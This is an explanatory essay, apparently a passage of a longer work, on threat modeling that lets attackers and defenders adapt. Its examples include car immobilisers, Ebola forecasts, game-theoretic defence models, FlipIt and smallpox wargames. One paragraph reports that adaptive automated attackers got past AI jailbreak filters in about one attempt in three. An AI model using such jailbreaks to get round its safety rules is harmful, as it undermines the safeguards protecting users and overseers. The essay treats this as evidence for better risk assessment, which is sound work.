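# Threat modeling that accounts for defenders adapting over time

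## What does a risk assessment miss when it holds defences fixed?

A threat model is a structured account of who could attack, by what route, against which defences, and with what harm. Software firms write threat models before they release a product, and a driver makes a rough one when deciding where to park. For the driver, the attacker is a thief, the route is hot-wiring (starting the engine without a key by joining the ignition wires), the defences are a door lock and a steering lock, and the harm is losing the car. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets much of the vocabulary of computer security, describes threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers "the attack and defense sides" of a system.

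A static assessment estimates risk by holding defences as they are on the day of the estimate. An insurer makes one when it prices next year's car theft cover from last year's thefts and the locks cars have now. NIST's *risk assessment* entry is slightly wider because it includes security controls "planned or in place", but it still leaves out any defences not yet planned and how attackers will respond to the listed controls. A dynamic assessment lets attackers, defenders or both change during the period it covers. The same insurer would then ask how many cars will have better locks by December and how thieves will try to get round them.

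Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, call one common family of static methods "snapshot models of risk" and offer a dynamic alternative. They treat the open flaws in a piece of software as a queue, where each flaw stays until someone patches or exploits it, whichever happens first. Tomorrow's number of open flaws is today's number plus the new ones, minus those patched or exploited.

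Defender adaptation is any change in defences in response to a threat, before or after the first attack. Car theft provides an example with decades of data. Around 1990, carmakers began to fit electronic immobilisers, which prevent hot-wiring by stopping the engine from starting without the right key. The European Union made them compulsory in new cars from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compares Dutch cars built before and after the rule and estimates that the device cut the overall rate of car theft by about half, on average, between 1995 and 2008. This estimate accounts for thieves who switched to older cars.

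Counter-adaptation happens when an attacker changes method or target in response to a new defence, which NIST describes in its *Threat Shifting* entry. Some Dutch thieves turned to cars without the device. Others stole keys from homes, restaurants and changing rooms, and after about ten years thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. Keyless cars later gave them another method. In England and Wales, offenders manipulated the signal of a remote locking device in 40% of vehicle thefts in 2022–23, and in about 60% of those in London, according to survey figures in the BBC's *Electronic devices used for car thefts set to be banned*.

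Response lag is the time from the first usable sign of a threat to a defence working at scale. Immobilisers protect a car from the day it leaves the factory, but they took years to spread because most cars on the road are old. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a British government study, estimated that immobilisers took between eight and 14 years from their first appearance to reach half of all vehicles in the seven countries it examined. In Australia, thefts kept rising until 2001 because thieves still had plenty of unprotected cars to choose from. Recorded thefts fell by 34 to 46% in the five years after each country passed the halfway mark. Immobilisers were not the only cause, since thefts in England and Wales had been falling for years before that point, and the study tentatively attributes between a quarter and a half of the drop there to immobilisers.

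The exposure window is the period when an attack is possible but the defence against it is not yet in place. For the owner of a 1990 hatchback, it runs from the day thieves learn to hot-wire that model until the owner fits an immobiliser or scraps the car. The window often overlaps with the response lag, which starts when somebody could notice the threat. That may be long after the attack became possible.

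### Preparation, reaction and redesign

Defenders can act before an attack. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government, and they brought forward their own systems' switch to newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, but the companies described no attack that used them and saw no immediate threat to the public. If everyone who relies on the old methods switches before an attacker finds the same weaknesses, there will be no exposure window. That is far from certain, because the two companies can set a date only for themselves.

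Preparation is also the easiest kind of adaptation to overrate, because no attack has tested it yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures that could help societies withstand harm from AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to cyberattacks. It describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

Defenders react after an attack, and a risk assessment has to count the harm done in the meantime. Britain's response to keyless car theft shows this delay. Police used to have to prove that someone had used a signal device in a particular offence. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to possess such a device without a legitimate purpose, with up to five years in prison, as the National Vehicle Crime Reduction Partnership (NVCRP) explains in *New legislation strengthens action against keyless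 vehicle theft*. The new offence came three years after the 2022–23 survey figures, and passing the law does not yet provide a defence that works at scale.

Lasting redesign removes a whole class of attack. Many software attacks depend on memory-safety flaws, mistakes that let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. The programming language Rust prevents most of these flaws by design. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android operating system for the first time. He puts their density at about 1,000 per million lines in Android's older languages, C and C++, and at 0.2 per million in its Rust code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in some five million lines, which Google caught before release, so the ratio is rough, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. The old code remains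 in use, so this sort of redesign brings its benefits over years.

The immobiliser was also a redesign. It worked without any action by the driver, and Morgan and colleagues found that it remained a strong deterrent for more than two decades. It prevented hot-wiring, but people who wanted to steal cars found other ways to do it.

The three kinds can overlap, because preparation and reaction differ in timing while redesign differs in depth. The move to new cryptographic standards, for example, is preparation but also redesign, since the new standards rest on different mathematics. Climate science makes a similar division. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, writes in one summary that human adaptation can be "anticipatory or reactive", and its *Annex I Glossary* has a separate term, transformational adaptation, for changes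 to the fundamental attributes of a system. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts measures by function, into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects. Timing and depth are more convenient for estimating risk, because timing determines how long the harm grows unchecked and depth determines how long the gain from a defence lasts.

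### Errors in both directions

A static assessment overstates harm when defenders would have responded. In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected what would happen if nothing changed. Their paper, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues), gave about 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The two countries' final count was 24,802, according to the CDC's *2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (2016), less than a twentieth of even the lower projection. There were treatment units, safer burials and changes in people's behaviour in the meantime, but the totals alone don't show how much each contributed. The researchers had called the higher projections very unlikely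 once the planned measures took hold.

The same error occurs in tests of AI systems as hackers, which usually run on a cyber range, a simulated network with no active defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added an AI defender, and attackers succeeded less often across the scenarios it evaluated. However, not every failed attack can be credited to the defender. In one scenario, the attacker got nowhere because the network already had strong passwords and similar protection, while the defender was setting up firewall rules on its own machine. In another case, the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

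A static assessment understates harm when attackers respond to the defences it relies on. Developers put filters around AI models to block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two such filters against automated attackers that learn from each failure. A filter that had held a fixed attack's success rate to nearly zero failed in roughly one attempt in three, so the earlier figure would have badly understated the risk. Similarly, Morgan and colleagues note that some car thieves whom immobilisers did not deter turned to burglary and robbery to get car keys, crimes that harm victims more than the theft of a parked car does.

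The two errors need not cancel out. The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders move faster. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue on general grounds, not from measurements, that attackers tend to have the advantage. Exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than a comprehensive defence, which needs many parties to cooperate and keep adapting. The car record partly supports this argument. Protecting the fleet took about a decade, as they would expect, but thieves also needed about ten years to break the immobiliser itself.

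### How much a delay costs

A small calculation gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that incidents of some new kind of attack start at 1 a day and double every 10 days. After a response lag of L days the defence works at scale, and from then on incidents halve every 10 days. Growth at this pace is about 6.9% a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 10). Adding up the rise and the fall gives

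total incidents ≈ 14.4 × (2 × 2^(L/10) − 1)

where 14.4 is 10 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. With a lag of 30 days, incidents climb to 8 a day and come to about 216 in all, 101 on the way up and 115 on the way down. With a lag of 60 days they climb to 64 a day and come to about 1,830. Doubling the lag has multiplied the harm by eight and a half.

| Assumption about the defence | Highest daily rate | Total incidents |
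|---|---|---|
| Instant response | 1 | 14 |
| Response after 30 days | 8 | 216 |
| Response after 60 days | 64 | 1,830 |
| No response, counted to day 120 | 4,096 | 59,000 |

If defenders actually take 30 days to respond, assuming an instant response gives an estimate 15 times too low, and assuming no response gives one about 270 times too high. The no-response estimate also depends on when the analyst stops counting, and becomes 3.8 million if the count runs to day 180.

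Speed also matters more than strength in this example. If the lag is still 30 days but a weaker defence halves incidents only every 20 days, the total rises from 216 to about 330, a much smaller increase than the one caused by arriving 30 days late. The same calculation can include counter-adaptation. By day 60 the original defence has brought incidents back to 1 a day. If attackers bypass it that day and defenders need another 30 days to respond, the cycle repeats and the total reaches about 420.

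The calculation above depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Ebola cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days, and at that pace a 30-day delay should multiply the daily count by about 2.8. In Meltzer and colleagues' more detailed epidemic model, each 30-day delay roughly tripled the peak. The calculation also assumes that cases fall as fast as they rose, which was nearly true in the model once about 70% of patients were effectively isolated. For a threat that grows slowly or not at all, a month's delay adds little more than a month's incidents.

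### Uses of a static assessment

An estimate with fixed defences is still useful as a baseline, because somebody deciding whether to pay for a response needs to know how much harm to expect if nothing is done. In their retrospective *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write that CDC leaders and other US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the projections. This is the CDC's account of its own work, and the officials also had other evidence. Still, a forecast that helps bring about a response is useful, even though the response then makes the forecast wrong.

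Over short periods the baseline can also serve as a prediction, because defences have little time to change. When the CDC team checked its model against cases reported about two weeks after its last data, the model's estimate was 8.8% too high for Liberia and 7.6% too low for Sierra Leone. The team suggested that it might be more appropriate to limit projections to about three months. A sensible rule is to trust a static forecast for about as long as defenders take to respond, and to read anything beyond that as what would happen if nobody acted.

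Engineers also use static estimates as a worst case, which works only if the estimate leaves the attacker free to choose how to attack. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), a survey of risk methods for communication networks, describes a robust worst-case approach that assumes the attacker always picks the most damaging course. This gives a guaranteed limit on the damage even when nobody knows what the attacker wants. An assessment that fixes both the defences and the attacker's method, like the test that produced the near-zero jailbreak figure, offers no such guarantee.

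A static assessment that tests two burglar alarms against the same break-in may overrate both and still rank them correctly, provided that burglars find both equally hard to get round. If one is easier to get round, the ranking can be wrong too. Steering locks and immobilisers both cut car theft when they were introduced. Morgan and colleagues found that steering locks seem to have held thieves off only for a limited period, while immobilisers kept working for more than twenty years. A comparison on the day of installation would have missed that difference.

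## How can a model let attacker and defender respond to each other?

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the risk of a terrorist attack using each one. The model was an event tree, a diagram that divides a possible attack into steps and assigns a probability to each outcome of each step. An analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the chance of that scenario, then multiplies by the expected deaths to get its contribution to the risk. The department took the method from nuclear reactor safety, where a typical step is whether a valve opens or sticks.

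The tree had 17 steps, which the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* lists in order. They run from how often a group attacks, through its choice of target, agent and means of dispersal, to whether anyone detects the release. Terrorists decide the outcome of 12 steps, and at the other five the authorities may intercept the attack or notice it. Specialists estimated thousands of probabilities for each agent. The tree treated a terrorist's choice of target as a random event, like the valve.

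The Department of Homeland Security had asked for an outside review of its biological threat risk assessment, and a National Research Council committee published one in 2008, *A Call for Change*. The committee's main objection was that terrorists watch the defences and choose whatever serves their aims, so the probability of each choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The chapter on remedies, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management*, adds that the estimates of what terrorists would choose took no account of the damage each choice would do.

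The committee also found mathematical errors, and it could not check the results. The department had divided every risk by an undisclosed constant so that the 28 average risks added up to 1. Readers could learn that one agent was twice as risky as another, but not whether either was likely to kill ten people or ten thousand. The committee advised against using the model until the department had corrected these faults. The department replied in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, where it promised to incorporate whatever input was credible and substantiated.

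As a smaller recommendation, the committee wanted to remove the step in the tree that allowed for a series of attacks by the same group, because every assumption and number in the model would change after a first attack.

### An example with two targets

Suppose terrorists could attack a stadium, A, where a successful attack would do 100 units of harm, or a station, B, where it would do 60. An attack succeeds with probability 0.8 at a target without guards and 0.2 at a target with them. Specialists put the chance that the terrorists choose A at 0.7. With no guards anywhere, the expected loss is

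0.7 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 60 = 70.4

Guarding A changes the 0.8 in the first term to 0.2, and the total falls to 28.4. The guards seem to remove 60% of the risk.

That result holds only if the terrorists keep choosing the stadium (A) seven times in ten after the guards arrive. Terrorists who compare the two targets would choose A at first, because the expected harm is 80 there and 48 at B. Guards reduce the expected harm at A to 20, so the terrorists switch to B. The guards therefore reduce the expected harm by 40%, from 80 to 48, but what remains is nearly 70% larger than the figure from the tree.

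The tree also understates the value of the next purchase. If B gets guards too, the terrorists return to A and the loss is 20, so the second set of guards is worth 28 units. In the tree it is worth only 10.8, because guards at B matter only if B is attacked, and the specialists gave that a three in ten chance. A city that relied on the tree might decide that the second set was not worth the money.

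### Can experts supply the probabilities?

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the department's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They regarded expected loss as a useful first indicator of risk, and argued that every probability, whether it concerns an earthquake or a terrorist, depends on what the analyst currently knows. On that view, specialists can re-estimate the 0.7 once A has guards. If they then assign 0.95 to B, the tree gives a loss of 46.6, close to the 48 above.

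This argument is correct as far as it goes, but it leaves the hardest part of the work to the specialists instead of the model. They have to make new estimates for every defence plan under consideration, and to do that well, they have to work out what the attacker would do under each one.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that such estimates can mislead even when the specialists are unbiased and well trained. In one example, specialists rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too hard. The attacker then carries out the third, so any ranking the specialists produce will be wrong.

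Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may also know things that the defenders don't. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between two ports. An attack on the first has a 30% chance of working and an attack on the second has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. Defenders can spend their whole budget on one port and cut deaths there to 100,000, or split it and cut deaths at either port to 200,000. An attacker with the same information as the defenders would always choose the second port, so the usual calculation assigns the whole budget to that port.

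Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether the plan against the second port will work. Four times in ten it won't, and the attacker switches to the first port. Concentrating the budget on the second port then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting it saves 576,000. If the attacker's research shifts the odds only a little, concentrating is still the better choice. The defenders therefore need some idea of what the attacker can find out, which they can't get from a single probability of attack.

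Past data can mislead in a similar way. The next table shows the number of successful attacks of two types in another of their invented examples.

| Who attacks | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both groups together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type 2 is easier for both groups, and looks harder in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. Defenders who see only that row would strengthen their defences against type 1. If that pushed attackers towards type 2, each group's success rate would roughly double.

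Supporters of the method suggested that intelligence analysts could take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox argued in a published reply that the attempt may be worse than useless when terrorists know things that the analysts do not. Their examples prove that this can happen, but don't show how often. They also rely on Philip Tetlock's research on expert political judgement, which they read as finding that such forecasts were slightly less useful than random guesses. Tetlock's forecasters were predicting politics in general, so his research gives a reason to doubt the 0.7 but doesn't measure how wrong it is.

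### Letting the attacker choose

The smallest fix keeps the tree and changes only the terrorists' steps. The National Academies committee proposed that at each of these steps the program pick the option with the greatest expected damage. Steps that are a matter of chance to the terrorists, such as whether the police intercept a shipment, keep their probabilities.

A defender-attacker-defender model goes further and includes the defender's choices before and after the attack. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, describe such models for systems like power grids and pipelines. The defender moves first and spends a limited budget on protection. The attacker sees the result and strikes with a limited number of teams. The defender then runs what is left as well as possible, for instance by sending electricity along other lines. In symbols, the model finds

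min over w, max over x, min over y of cost(w, x, y)

where w is the protection plan, x is the attack and y is the way of running the damaged system. The logic runs from right to left. For each pair of w and x there is a cheapest way to keep the system going. For each w, the attacker picks the x that makes this cheapest way as expensive as possible. The defender picks the w for which that worst case is least bad. In the two-target example, guarding A leaves a worst case of 48 and guarding B leaves 80, so a city that can afford guards at one target should put them at A.

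This can be done on paper for two targets, but the answers are less obvious for larger systems. Brown and colleagues tried the model on a standard test grid with 69 power lines, where the attacker could make four strikes and the defender could protect eight lines. With no protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour, mostly in unmet demand for electricity. The best protection plan cut this to $421,028 and included only two of the four lines hit in that attack. Protecting all four first, which might seem more natural, and then using the rest of the budget as well as possible left a cost of $538,192, about 28% more, because the attacker struck elsewhere.

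The committee proposed the same structure for bioterrorism. The government first buys vaccines and other defences, on a scale that terrorists are bound to notice. The terrorists then choose the most damaging attack still open to them, and the government limits the damage with what it has. For example, it can hand out an anthrax vaccine after the attack only if it bought the vaccine beforehand. The model therefore includes a response only if the defender has already paid for the means to carry it out.

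The attacker in this model knows the system perfectly and always finds the worst attack, so the result is a worst-case limit on the damage. The limit holds only if the attacker makes no more strikes than the analyst assumed, and Brown and colleagues advise solving the model for a range of numbers. Planning for the worst case can also direct money to defending against an attack that nobody intends to carry out. In 2006, they could not yet solve the three-stage model for a full-scale grid. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, later developed a solution method and a realistic version of the model for a transport network.

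For estimating risk over time, the larger gap is that the model includes the order of moves but omits how long they take. The defender finishes protecting the lines before the attacker sees the protection, and the attacker strikes only once. The calculation therefore leaves out response lag unless the analyst adds it, for example by letting the attacker strike when the defender has protected only half the lines in the plan.

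### Random patrols

In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one side commits to a choice and the other observes it before choosing. The defender-attacker-defender model is a game of this kind in which the attacker sees everything, but defenders can often do better by hiding some information from the attacker.

Brown and colleagues give an example from the US border near Yuma, Arizona, where an infiltrator looks for the route with the lowest chance of detection. With no improvements, that chance was 4%. Adding visible defenses (two checkpoints, an observation post, road patrols, sensors and a helicopter) raised it to 11%. One hidden field of sensors and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%. The researchers put little weight on the absolute figures, and they expect infiltrators to discover the hidden defenses eventually.

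Moving guards at random lets a defender keep much of their benefit after attackers learn about them. Suppose the city in the earlier example has one team of guards and randomly places it at A on a fraction c of days and at B on the rest. The terrorists know c but not where the team will be on the day. The expected loss is then 80 − 60c if they attack A and 12 + 36c if they attack B. At c = 0.71, the expected loss is about 37.5 whichever they attack, compared with 48 when the team always guarded A.

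Los Angeles International Airport adopted a schedule of this kind in 2007. ARMOR, a program developed by researchers at the University of Southern California, chose times and places for vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols in its terminals. Such a program needs four numbers for each target: the attacker's and the defender's gain or loss, with and without guards. It looks for the set of probabilities that leaves the defender best off when the attacker responds optimally, then uses them to draw each day's schedule at random. Attacks on any one airport are too rare to show directly whether the schedule prevents them.

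Those numbers are easy to get wrong because the attacker's gains are a guess. Suppose the city believes that the terrorists care only about success, not the size of the harm. It can then place the team at A on slightly more than half of days, which makes an attack slightly more likely to succeed at B. If the city is right, the terrorists attack B and the loss is about 30. If they do care about size, they attack A and the loss is about 50. Acting on a belief about the attacker's aims can therefore lead to a smaller or larger loss than 37.5, depending on whether the belief is right, while the 37.5 itself did not depend on any such belief.

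It depends on keeping the day's schedule secret. If the terrorists can see where the team is before they strike, they always attack the other target, and the average loss rises to 57, which is worse than leaving the guards at A permanently.

### When the attacker's aims are uncertain

Game theory usually assumes that both sides know the rules and the payoffs, and that each knows the other knows them. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* calls this assumption strict and unrealistic. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposed an alternative that supports one side, usually the defender, and treats the other side's thinking as uncertain.

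The defender can still act first while the attacker watches, but now the defender doesn't know the attacker's aims. In *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020), the analyst first sets down beliefs about what the opponent wants, can do and thinks likely, and how the opponent makes decisions. The analyst then solves the problem from the opponent's side. Because the beliefs are uncertain, the result is a probability for each possible attack, and the defender chooses the plan with the best expected outcome given those probabilities.

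In the two-target example, the defender may be unsure how much more the terrorists value a success at A than one at B. Suppose any ratio between 1 and 6 seems equally likely. With no guards, the terrorists prefer A at every ratio in that range. With guards at A, success there is a quarter as likely as at B, so they prefer A only if they value success there more than four times as much, which has a probability of 0.4. The expected loss with guards at A is therefore 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 48, or 36.8.

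| How the terrorists choose | No guards | Guards at A | Guards at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability of 0.7 for A | 70.4 | 28.4 | 17.6 |
| Best target, aims known | 80 | 48 | 20 |
| Best target, aims uncertain | 80 | 36.8 | 20 |

The probability of an attack on A falls from 1 to 0.4 when the guards arrive, and nobody had to estimate either number directly, which is what the committee meant by an output. The answer still depends on something the specialists have to estimate. If the ratio could be anything from 1 to 4, the loss with guards at A would be 48, and if it could be anything from 1 to 10, about 29. That range is as wide as the difference between the tree's result and the game's. The improvement is that specialists now judge what terrorists want, which may stay much the same from year to year, and the model calculates how their behaviour changes with the defences.

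The method is harder to apply when neither side sees the other's move. The attacker's choice then depends on what the attacker expects the defender to do, so the defender has to estimate what the attacker believes, and in principle what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on. The analyst has to stop at some level but has little evidence for choosing which one. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes judging the likelihood of other people's actions as the recurrent problem of decision analysis, the tradition the method comes from.

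### Repeated takeovers

All of these models end after one round, but few real contests do. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses a game that never ends. The game is meant to represent intruders who take over a computer system and stay there unnoticed. Three of the researchers worked at the security company RSA, which suffered such an intrusion in 2011.

An attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any time by pressing a button, but each press carries a penalty. The attacker's press represents a break-in, and the defender's represents a reset, such as a new password or a clean reinstallation of the software. Neither player sees the other's presses, and they can find out who is in control only by pressing. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus their average penalty for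 pressing.

In the simplest version, the defender resets every D days and the attacker breaks in every T days, each from a random starting point, with D no longer than T. A break-in happens in a fraction D/T of the intervals between resets. It comes at a random moment in the interval, so it lasts D/2 days on average. The attacker therefore has control for D/(2T) of the time.

van Dijk and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium, the pair of intervals at which neither player can gain by changing alone. Suppose a reset costs the defender as much as 10 days without control, and a break-in costs the attacker as much as 15 days of control is worth. In equilibrium the defender resets every 30 days and the attacker breaks in every 45. The attacker has control a third of the time, which exactly pays for the break-ins and leaves no profit.

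If the cost of a reset falls to 5 days, the defender still resets every 30 days, but the attacker now breaks in only every 90 days and has control a sixth of the time. The lower cost helps the defender here because it changes the attacker's behaviour. An assessment that held the attacker's rate fixed would show only the money saved.

The defender can do better still by resetting slightly more often. At one reset every 29 days, a break-in gives the attacker 14.5 days of control on average, less than the 15 days deducted for making it, so a sensible attacker gives up. If the deduction for each reset is still the original 10 days, the defender's score nearly doubles, from 0.33 to about 0.66. This works only if the attacker knows how often the resets happen, because otherwise the attacker has no reason to stop.

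But an attacker who learns the date of the last reset can break in just after it and stay for almost the full 29 days. In practice, the attacker often knows more than the defender. Someone with a stolen password can discover a reset by trying to log in, while the owner who changes it doesn't learn whether anyone had stolen it. The defender can instead reset at random times, so that a reset is equally likely tomorrow whether the last one was yesterday or a month ago. Knowing the date of the last reset then doesn't help the attacker. This protection costs more because it requires more frequent resets. An attacker who breaks in at once can now expect to stay for the full average interval between resets, so the defender has to bring that average below 15 days to make break-ins unprofitable.

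FlipIt measures harm by time in control, which suits a hijacked server better than a stolen document, since a thief needs the document only once. The costs also never change, so neither side learns from experience and no defence becomes less effective. An analyst could change the costs from one period to the next, but FlipIt doesn't supply the new values. Van Dijk and colleagues left the case where both players adjust to what they learn during the game as an open problem. *FlipThem* extends the game in a different direction, to cover several resources at once.

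### Moves missing from the list

All these calculations cover only the moves that somebody listed beforehand. The 2006 bioterrorism tree had no path for an attack with two biological agents at once. In the power grid example, the attacker could cut only lines, although the test grid also had 66 generating units and 10 high-voltage transformers. A plan that is optimal against attacks on lines may not protect against an attack on a transformer.

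In basic FlipIt, each player has one kind of move, and it always takes control. Van Dijk and colleagues sketch a version in which each player has two kinds. The attacker can use a published flaw or spend more resources to use a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The defender can install a patch, which takes little effort, or reinstall the software. Only reinstalling removes an intruder who came in through a zero-day. A defender who knows only the basic game might patch on schedule for years while such an intruder stays in control.

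A mathematical model can't include a move that nobody has thought of. To find such moves, the National Academies committee recommended red-team exercises, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. It considered them a fairly cheap way to find what decision makers have overlooked, but not a way to decide how much to spend on each defence.

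## What can red-team and blue-team wargames show?

In a wargame, a red team attacks, a blue team defends, and each reacts to what the other does. A third group, called control or the white cell, runs the game and decides what happens. In War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, the retired Marine officers Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge quote a US Naval War College definition that excludes operations by actual forces. A wargame in this sense takes place on paper, on a map or on computers.

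Suppose a museum uses a wargame to test whether thieves could steal its best painting. Each turn represents one evening. Blue tells control where the guards will be, red tells control what the thieves will do, and neither side hears the other's orders. Control works out the result and tells each side only what it would have learned in real life. Blue hears that a van has parked behind the building, and red hears that the side door has a new lock. If red cuts the power, control has to decide whether the alarm still rings. It can consult a rule book, roll dice, run a computer model or ask an alarm engineer. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) collects methods that range from a military computer model to the free judgement of experts. After the last turn, both sides meet for a review, where blue learns what red was planning.

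In free play, the thieves may try anything that real thieves could, and they may win. In a scripted exercise, the organisers fix the break-in beforehand so that the guards can practise their response. This shows whether the guards know whom to call, but not what thieves might think of.

In a technical red-team test, the museum hires a specialist to break into the actual building. Nobody has to judge the result, because the lock either holds or fails. But the test covers only the building as it is that night and the methods the specialist tries. AI developers test their models for jailbreaks in much the same way.

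### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve current and former senior officials played the US National Security Council during an imaginary smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. The script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), divides the exercise into three meetings, set on 9, 15 and 22 December 2002. The organisers, playing deputies and advisers, briefed the council, handed out memos and showed television news clips, and the players then decided what to do. Nobody played the terrorists, so the blue team faced a disease and a vaccine shortage but no opponent who could change plans.

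CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) summarises the designers' journal article on the results. In the scenario, terrorists had infected 3,000 people in three shopping malls, and the country had 12 million doses of vaccine. The players decided to vaccinate patients' contacts and essential workers first. By the second meeting, 2,000 people had fallen ill and 1.25 million doses remained. By the third, there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and no more vaccine would arrive for at least four weeks. Advisers told the players that in the worst case, without new vaccine or broad containment, the epidemic could reach 3 million cases and 1 million deaths.

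The players often asked for information that nobody could supply quickly, such as where the attacks had happened. Some wanted to quarantine whole areas before they understood what that would involve. State and federal leaders also quarrelled over vaccine and isolation. The organisers had scripted part of this conflict, including a statement by a fictional governor of Texas who closed the border with Oklahoma. Keating's objection is better evidence because he was a serving governor. He said that he and his fellow governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies".

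Critics focused on the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. The designers set it at 10, based on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, and the players saw a historical range of 13 to 20 on a briefing slide. J. Michael Lane, who once ran the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, said patients rarely infected more than two or three others. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, he also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively.

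Other estimates fell between Lane's figure and the designers'. In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (2001), Meltzer, Damon and colleagues assumed that each patient would infect 3 people, and considered even that notably higher than most historical averages. The British researchers Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated 4 to 6, or perhaps 10 to 12 for a short time before doctors recognised the disease, according to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001). Gani and Leach attributed the estimates of 10 to 20 to unusual outbreaks.

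The totals depend heavily on this choice. If 3,000 people each infect 10 others and the disease spreads this way for three rounds, about 3.3 million people catch it, close to the worst case in the exercise. If each person infects 3 others instead, the total is 120,000.

The designers answered that they had not meant their assumptions as mathematical predictions. This is a fair answer for the vaccine shortage, which a lower reproduction number would not have changed. By the script's own dates, almost all the vaccine was gone by 15 December, five days before anyone infected by the first patients would fall ill. Vaccine ran short because officials in the story gave way to political pressure between the first two meetings and sent large shipments to the affected states. However, it was the organisers who assumed that officials would give way.

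The answer doesn't cover what happened to the totals afterwards. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, referred to Dark Winter several times, and the government planned to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people in stages. *Scientific American* traced that plan partly to mock scenarios and mathematical models. Lane would have started by vaccinating about 40,000 emergency workers. In *Unprepared*, Andrew Lakoff describes the exercise as a teaching tool that biodefence advocates developed to convince officials of the threat. People who find a story convincing are likely to remember its numbers.

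The organisers of Atlantic Storm, a later smallpox game, chose a reproduction number of 1 to 3 so that a wide range of health officials would accept it. One organiser said in Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* that the problem was big enough with conservative estimates. This choice removes the objection about exaggeration, but a single value can still mislead. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks since the Second World War, found that their speed and duration varied widely with local circumstances.

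### Millennium Challenge 2002

A year after Dark Winter, the US military held a much larger game with a real red team. Millennium Challenge 2002 cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some of them in live manoeuvres alongside the computer simulation. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the game was meant to assess new concepts, chiefly "rapid decisive operations".

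Zenko (2015) interviewed most of the senior officials involved in the wargame for *Millennium Challenge*. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a blue team of 350 people, whose forces were those the Pentagon imagined America would have in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led a red team of 90, which most people took to represent Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, promised free play and said that red could win.

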